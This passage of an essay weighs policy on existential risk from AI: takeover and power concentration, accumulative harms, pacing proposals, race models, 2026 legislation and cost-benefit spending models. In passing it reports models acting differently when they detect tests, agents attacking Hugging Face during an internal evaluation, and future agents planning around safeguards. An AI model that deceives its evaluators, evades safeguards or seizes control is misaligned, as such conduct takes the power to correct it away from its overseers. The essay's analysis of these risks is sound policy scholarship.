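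Thompson grants that a superintelligence may be misaligned, seek resources and be stronger than humanity, but argues that it might not destroy people. If it wants zinc that people own, it can buy the zinc or steal it. Stealing is more profitable unless people can punish it. If people can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, stealing everything would drive them away and reduce what the first AI could take later. Even an AI with no rivals would do better to tax people than to ruin them, as long as it cares about future income. An AI with no lasting interest in humanity might also pay in advance for goods that people would otherwise refuse to produce.

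Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI gives too little weight to the future.

Most of this argument depends on people producing something that the AI wants. If machines could produce the same goods more cheaply, a patient AI might prefer to use the land and energy that people need. Even if people survived, being permanently taxed by a machine could count as an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have lost control of its future. The argument gives some reason to expect people to survive while an AI still depends on their work, but it doesn't show that they could regain their freedom.

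### Extreme concentration of power

AI could also give a few people lasting control over everyone else. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh warns that a government or company with superintelligent AI might gain such an advantage that competition, political correction and international negotiation stop working. He cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who compares such AI to a suddenly discovered country of 50 million geniuses who act ten times as fast as other people. The geniuses would be dangerous if they had their own aims or if they did exactly what one ruler wanted.

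Successful alignment research could therefore make this route easier. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do these jobs obediently, citizens would lose much of their power to resist. This might lead to an inescapable totalitarian regime, which Ord gives as an example of existential catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues do not devote a separate chapter to concentration of power, but they warn that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of companies. A growing market share or a better-equipped police force may be either an early sign of danger or an ordinary event. Courts and legislatures therefore have to preserve checks on power before anyone can prove that AI has made those checks necessary.

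### Slow erosion and accumulated damage

People may lose influence even if nobody seizes it. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control when society relies so heavily on AI for decisions that human control weakens. They cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. These modest effects on particular tasks show that people can become dependent on AI, but they are weak evidence that a whole society would become unable to govern itself.

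Kasirzadeh develops a related idea of "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most writing about existential risk from AI instead concerns "decisive" events, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust hinders the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in this story is powerful enough to destroy civilisation.

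One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19's disruption of economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread quickly, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. The world recovered from COVID-19, partly because countries could share vaccines and knowledge. Her scenario is therefore more convincing as a global catastrophe than as an existential one, although a weakened society would also cope less well with an engineered pandemic or an AI that escaped control.

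For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI, comparable to controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends that many bodies monitor their own sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. It is hard to know when to act on accumulative risks, and she leaves open how to set the thresholds at which accumulated damage becomes dangerous.

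### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should stop treating AI as a potential new species. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They expect the same of AI, and don't think keeping it under control will require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

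Narayanan and Kapoor's case starts with the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to have a visible effect on productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. They expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect that as machines take over more tasks, people will spend more of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Familiar engineering methods can help with this supervision, such as automatic shutdowns and giving each system only the access it needs.

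Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to distinguish misuse from legitimate use. The same persuasive email, for example, can be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore rely mainly on email filters, secure software and checks on people who order biological materials. They expect these defences to help against misaligned AI too.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would shut it down and redesign it before it got as far as running a factory.

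Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm from AI. Many of their proposals, including early-warning systems, accident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help however AI develops. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They think it would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few organisations. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

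In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens accepts that the labour market may change slowly but still expects AI to alter human life more than any earlier technology. She argues in the LessWrong version, *AI is not normal technology*, that a gradual impact doesn't show that AI resembles past inventions. She thinks the policies proposed by those who see AI as normal technology may be right anyway, because a technology this unusual makes strong defences more important.

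A more damaging reply is that tests may not reveal how a system will behave in use. The paperclip robot's owner could see that it was misbehaving, but Bengio and colleagues report that models behave differently when they detect a test. If so, good behaviour in minor jobs is much weaker evidence that a system is safe in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by examining a model's internal workings and by using other AI systems. They may be right, but only if detection improves at least as fast as deception.

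The July incident supports part of each view. Narayanan and Kapoor locate most of the risk in the deployment of AI. But Greenblatt reports that the main model involved was internal, and the attack took place during an evaluation, so waiting for a product to reach customers would have been too late. However, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, the kind of precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The panel's deeper worry was that future agents might understand such safeguards and plan around them.

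The two sides disagree less about practical measures than about outlook. They differ mainly over steps such as releasing open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour release because it spreads power, but they admit that it might make a superintelligence harder to control. A developer can still publish a model after a year's delay, but can't withdraw it once it is public. Central control can also be hard to reverse, since a government or company that became dominant as the only authorised developer of advanced AI might refuse to give up its position.

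## The case for putting AI-specific measures first

People who would put AI first believe it accounts for the largest share of existential risk, the world spends little on making it safe, and time is short. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The median participant at the 2008 Oxford conference gave engineered pandemics a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. These estimates come from different people answering different questions, so their ranking is more informative than the gaps between them.

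The argument about time depends on AI's growing role in AI research. AI Futures Project team members give median forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2030 for the full automation of software engineering (*How to pace the US frontier*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be far short of an existential catastrophe, but he expects the potential damage to keep growing as AI systems become more capable.

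If these forecasts are right, AI safety has a deadline that the other priorities lack. Research on how to control advanced AI is useful only if it is finished before anyone builds a system that people can't correct, whereas a factory that can make vaccines quickly will still be useful in 2040.

### How much spending could be justified?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activities in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones points out that many experts think AI is at least this dangerous over the next decade or two, so a comparable effort might be worthwhile. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. This calculation includes only people who are already alive.

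Jones admits that the analogy is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would protect them, whereas nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy in AI. His formula therefore includes the effectiveness of the spending:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk.
- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
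- δ is the risk of extinction.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, divided by a year's consumption.

Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. Their product is 1.8%, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing AI risk.

His full model includes diminishing returns. In the baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which arises once, after ten years. Money can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

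Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero. The model recommends spending nothing when

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline W is 0.6, because the removable risk is 0.5% and remaining life will be worth about 120 years of consumption. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the money were one-fifth as effective.

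The 15.8% figure is inconsistent with Jones's own numbers, however. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about 1.6 years of GDP, but by those numbers people would pay only 0.6 years of GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. The model includes ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. If the cost is counted in every year, T drops out of the condition, the left side becomes 0.3, and the optimal spending in the baseline case is zero.

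With this correction, optimal spending in the model is about 8% of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones's conclusion therefore holds at AI researchers' median estimates of the risk, but not at his own baseline of 1%. The simulation average of 8.1% is too high for the same reason. The rough bound of 1.8% falls to about 0.2% of GDP a year over a decade, or some $50 billion a year for the United States. That is still hundreds of times the roughly $100 million that Trammell and Aschenbrenner say was spent specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds in 2020.

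The rough bound still implies that some spending is worthwhile where the corrected model implies that none is, because the two calculations use different figures for the return on safety spending. Jones assumed both figures, and nobody has measured either.

A programme of more ordinary size doesn't need to achieve much to be worthwhile. If the United States spent $100 billion on AI safety over ten years, and each life is valued at $10 million, the programme would have to prevent 10,000 expected American deaths. That means lowering the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, or 0.3% of an initial risk of 1%. Research that worked at all would probably pass this test, but a programme could fail it by paying for methods that don't carry over to more capable systems.

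### What the extra time is for

Safety research may come too late if companies build dangerous systems before researchers know how to control them. Many people who put AI-specific measures first therefore also want to slow the development of the most advanced systems, which they call "pacing the frontier". In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make such a slowdown possible.

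Amodei thinks a slowdown in AI development made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Researchers would have learned little from studying the alignment of those models. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to pace development:

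- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research
- a cap on existential risk, for example 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

The group considers the risk cap the best of these but also the hardest to run well. It acknowledges that a risk of 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

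Gan calculates whether a regulator could promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. In the scenario described earlier, development takes 18 months at full speed. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay, which means development must finish within 30 months. The cap limits the combined hazard from three companies to about 4.9% a month.

Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If the companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole job at least 17.2 months. That fits within the 30-month limit, but the companies also have to develop the model in that time. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the time limit.

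In one policy that can work, companies first spend a year doing only safety research, while their computing power quadruples. They can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

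Under this policy, companies could not serve customers for 30 months, which few could survive. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder version also leaves a risk of 8%, and companies can resume service after seven and a half months.

These results are very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. The scenario's inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals and offered the figures as an example. Gan also derives the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that a good risk cap would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The model therefore can't be evidence that safety research works, but it does show how much a regulator would need to know about that research before making promises.

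The model also shows that a monthly cap can permit a large total risk. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The total risk under Gan's policy is much lower only because the hazard stays well below the cap for most of that time.

### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, would pause later, and usually not for long. He considers only the interests of people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises average life expectancy as long as

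(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Few people would accept a gamble like that, and Bostrom's later models allow for this reluctance, for discounting, and for the chance to make AI safer by waiting.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% die each year. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 2.5%. If the risk is 20%, for instance, a year of safety work has to reduce it to about 18% to justify the wait.

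In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn fastest once they had the actual system to study, but after a while they would learn less from further waiting.

In Gan's scenario, an early pause works best. The best start date moves substantially only if stronger models make safety research more productive and older knowledge also loses much of its value. If productivity triples and half the older knowledge loses its value, a 12-month pause works best when it starts after about nine months. Even then, starting at the beginning is nearly as good, cutting the probability of catastrophe by 45 percentage points instead of 48.

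Bostrom and Gan differ mainly over whether a powerful system is dangerous before its release. In most of Bostrom's models, the danger from AI comes when people deploy it, while in Gan's it builds up for as long as the system is running. The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan's assumption, since the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. If a company built AGI and then paused for a long time before releasing it, the pause would be safe only if the company could contain the system.

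Bostrom also leaves future generations out of his calculation, and acknowledges that very long delays can be best if those generations are included. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's support for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Even if future generations are left out, as in Bostrom's calculation, a short pause at the right time is often worthwhile.

### Why companies may not slow down by themselves

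Competition can push companies to develop AI faster than any of them would like. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI. In their model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and AGI becomes more dangerous.

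In the model, firms race to build AGI if the market for it is large enough, even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. This can be rational for each firm, because staying out doesn't protect it from a disaster that a rival causes. Warning company leaders about the danger would change little, since they may already believe in it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Mergers are the most awkward remedy, because they would also concentrate power in fewer AI companies.

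### Laws, bills and talks in late 2026

By December 2026 governments had taken up parts of this programme, though mostly in voluntary or limited forms.

**Research funding.** Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments and companies start with a trial that devotes 5–20% of computing power to safety. Gan's results suggest that public money could also be used to measure how much different kinds of safety research reduce the danger.

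In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Anthropic has gone somewhat further by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI has promised to admit independent evaluators too.

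A legal duty to test models can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before a model is released. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing.

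**Transparency and licensing.** California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get permission in advance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so such rules could be limited to very few companies.

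In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a federal law that combines risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also opposes a broad ban on state AI laws, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* likewise says that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI but first need the capacity to evaluate it.

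**Compute rules.** Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring official approval for large training runs and making data centres report how their chips are used. Under this proposal, an international agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without certification couldn't import advanced chips. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but no international agency certifies countries' AI rules.

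**Pauses and bans.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Amodei considers stopping development both infeasible and undesirable. According to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump has rejected even a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

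**Talks with China.** The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that neither government put this in writing. A hotline could help contain an accident, but neither the hotline nor the agreement slows AI development. Alberto reports that Xi dismissed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

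### Is it too early for strict rules?

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI well but avoid heavy regulation until they clearly need it. This would avoid one of the ways Bostrom lists that a pause can backfire, in which it comes too early, brings no visible benefit and loses public support for a later, more important pause.

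The plan depends on governments noticing the danger in time and acting within months. In Gan's 18-month scenario, half of AI's progress and three-quarters of the danger come in the last three months, and hazards pass the cap after about 13 months. A legislature that waited for clear evidence might have only weeks to respond. Winter and Bullock's approach would be safer if lawmakers agreed in advance which test results or incidents would bring strict rules into force.

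### Rules that help the leaders

Large companies can afford audits and lawyers more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect them from competition. This objection is strongest when rules apply to every developer. If the rules covered only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single system, a start-up that adapts an existing model would face little extra cost. But such rules could still stop other companies from joining the leaders, and, judging by the race model, they might work partly because they limit the number of competitors.

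The leaders' support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that regulation would serve the public. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing towards superintelligence itself, even as it tries to raise their safety standards. Amodei concedes that Anthropic also speeds up the field by being ahead, but he thinks its influence on safety has been worth the acceleration.

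Officials could also misuse the rules. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could punish a company it disliked by pressuring the assessors who estimate its risk. Minimum shares of computing power are cruder, but they treat every company alike, and cheating is easier to prove.

### Development abroad

The larger a country's lead in AI, the longer it can slow down alone without being overtaken. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. On this estimate, the United States could slow down for most of a year and speed up again if China drew close. Amodei would also keep advanced chips from China and protect American models better against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic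 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Racing may not preserve the lead either. The AI Futures Project believes that American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could be further ahead when the lead matters most.

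These arguments support a delay of months, not decades. A longer delay would need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides complied. Bostrom warns that countries might cheat, or move their work into secret military projects with less oversight and less attention to safety. Enforcing the agreement could also require surveillance powers that a government might later abuse.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

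Work that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful. Training models on human feedback, for example, helped companies make them better behaved and also made them much more popular. Research into how models work internally could also show developers how to build stronger ones.

The AI Futures Project accounts for this effect. In its projection, companies give 70% of their computing power to customers, 25% to safety and 5% to improving capabilities. The project assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% would, which doubles the effective effort on capabilities. Development would still be much slower than in Gan's full-speed scenario, where half of all computing power goes to capabilities.

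The group's remedy is to make companies publish the results of their required safety research. A company that used the computing power set aside for this research to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But publication would also help foreign rivals, and companies might keep their best models out of the research to protect their secrets. The group suggests starting with 5% of computing power, so that the harm would be small even if companies used all of it to improve capabilities.

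Funders can reduce the risk that safety work speeds up AI development by choosing projects that do little to improve AI products, such as tests for deception, secure facilities for dangerous experiments and ways to verify how companies use their chips. Research on making models follow instructions is more likely to speed up development, and companies already have commercial reasons to pay for it.

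## The case for funding every measure that passes a cost-benefit test

Advocates of growth, pandemic defences and AI safety each ask governments to put one thing first. Shulman and Thornley think a government can avoid much of that choice by comparing the costs and benefits of each measure, as it already does for road safety, and funding every measure that is worth more than it costs. On their figures, the United States should pay for nuclear, biological and AI measures all at once.

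### How the calculation works

Shulman and Thornley project that their programme would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list total $319.6 billion.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, continued for a second five years | $176.4 billion |
| The largest version of the Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion |
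| A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

They judge that the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a global catastrophe in their sense kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. The rest is arithmetic:

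- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points (0.1 × 5/9).
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

For the average American, this means paying about $1,200 to lower the risk of death by roughly 1 in 1,800.

Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value of a statistical life in the Department of Transportation's range and the highest official discount rate. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and their own best guess of a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

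This case does not depend on concern for future generations. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, more than the programme costs. The calculation also leaves out everyone in other countries and every disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. The biological measures may pay for themselves just by preventing pandemics like COVID-19.

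### Why not ask governments for more?

People who think the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad might want governments to go much further. If the future is as large as Bostrom estimates, even a tiny cut in existential risk could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today.

Shulman and Thornley describe what a government that accepted this might do. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to rebuild civilisation. To fund these measures, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. Voters would reject it, and imposing it on them would be wrong. A cost-benefit test, by contrast, relies largely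 on what citizens are willing to pay, so policies that pass it rarely require much more from them than is in their own interest.

They also argue that little would be lost by funding only measures that pass the cost-benefit test, because many of the best measures against extinction pass it and measures often make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halved the chance of an outbreak would reduce that risk by 0.5 percentage points. But if an early-warning system had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, safer research would reduce the risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

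This example works because both measures guard against the same chain of events. When the risks are separate, reducing one makes reducing the other more valuable, since preventing a pandemic is worth more if AI isn't going to destroy civilisation anyway. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to stop adding biosecurity measures eventually, but a poor reason to neglect a whole category of risk. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much existential risk either policy would remove, so their claim that the cost-benefit policy would do almost as well is a judgement.

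They want people who care most about the distant future to commit to this compromise and not lobby for more, even in private. They fear that the public will otherwise suspect such people of wanting to sacrifice the living, and will shut them out of policymaking altogether.

### What the total hides

The estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what is known about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They consider this a low bar but don't defend the figure in detail.

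The programme would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Whether that is plausible depends on how large the risk is. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. On those figures, the programme has to remove only about a thirtieth of the risk. If the true risk were 0.2% a decade, it would have to remove almost a third, which is much harder to believe. A reader can accept the argument without a precise estimate of the risk, as long as they think it is well above a few tenths of a percent a decade.

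A favourable total also gives little information about which measures deserve the money. AI work gets at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion, or about 3%, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's estimates. The table below splits the $646 billion benefit under two invented assumptions about how much of the risk reduction comes from the AI work.

| Share of the risk reduction from AI work | Return on AI spending | Return on everything else |
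|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 6.5 times its cost | 1.9 times its cost |
| Five-ninths, the same as AI's share of the risk | 36 times its cost | 0.9 times its cost |

If the AI work provides a tenth of the reduction, both parts of the programme pass, but AI is by far the better investment. If it provides five-ninths, the other measures fail unless smaller disasters are also counted. Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate, or whether $10 billion of AI research would achieve anything. But a government that looked only at the total could spend too little on its best option and still conclude that the programme passes.

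The same problem arises within biosecurity, where the largest observatory would cost $87 billion more over ten years than the next size down. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the extra spending is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by a further 0.013 percentage points, or brings other benefits of equal value. To apply their rule properly, officials would have to test each addition separately.

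The rule also assumes that a government can fund everything that passes. If the budget is fixed, ministers still need to rank programmes, because one that returns 1.6 times its cost may have to compete with something better. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a review of ordinary disaster prevention, such as flood defences, in which the median return was about four times the cost. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate is below that median, but their best guess is above it.

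### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Testing each measure separately can give the wrong answer if the measures are large enough. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it may be best not to avert some catastrophes, even when averting each one on its own would be worth more than it costs.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and later. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, which corresponds to γ = 2 in the growth models, so a given loss of consumption lowers welfare more when people are poorer.

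| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

While both catastrophes are coming, people would pay up to 40% of their consumption to avert one of them, so at a price of 35%, averting either one passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone. Part of that value comes from the threat of the other catastrophe, because people who expect to be very poor later have more reason to protect what they will have left. Once they have averted one catastrophe, averting the other is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, which is less than the price, so the best choice is to avert exactly one.

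Starting with the best single project and adding others doesn't always work either. To compare combinations, Martin and Pindyck convert each project's value w and cost c, both as shares of consumption, into changes in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − c)^(1−γ) − 1

The best set of projects has the highest score on

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

Suppose γ is 2, project X costs a third of consumption and is worth half, and projects Y and Z each cost a fifth and are worth three-eighths. X is the best single project, with a score of 1.33. Adding Y raises the score to 1.39, and adding Z as well lowers it to 1.37. But Y and Z without X score 1.41, so someone who starts with X and adds projects one at a time would miss the best combination.

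Martin and Pindyck also give rough numbers for seven real dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. At γ = 2, they find that society should avert all of them except climate change and earthquakes. At γ = 4, which gives more weight to the worst outcomes, it should avert climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The mega-virus is worth averting at every combination of γ and discount rate for which they report a result. That supports the case for pandemic preparedness, although their list doesn't include AI or war between nuclear powers. They also simply assume that spending 2% of consumption every year, forever, would eliminate the danger of a mega-virus. For the United States, that is roughly $400 billion a year.

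In a later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) count deaths as well as lost consumption and find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

The ordinary test still works when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. It also works at any size if γ is exactly 1. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost $40 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of American GDP, and remove only a small part of the risk, so Martin and Pindyck's correction would hardly change their result. The correction would matter a great deal if a government spent 8% of GDP on AI safety, which is optimal in some cases in Jones's model, and officials would then have to reconsider what pandemic defences are worth. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, most cost-benefit work on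 global catastrophes still covers only a single risk.

### A law that asks for a comparison

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US government to look at these risks together. The original bill would have set up an interagency committee to do this, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final law gives the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who must consult more than a dozen other departments and agencies.

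The law, now part of the U.S. Code, required a first report by December 2023 and requires another every ten years. Each report must give expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, stating likelihood and consequences separately. It must do the same for the most worrying individual threats where this is "reasonably feasible and credible". It must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade.

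The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent dictatorship or an AI that ruled over living people would not count. Both could still qualify as global catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as events that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide.

### Why RAND didn't rank the risks

RAND, a research organisation, assessed six hazards at the request of the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising.

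| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Probably rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
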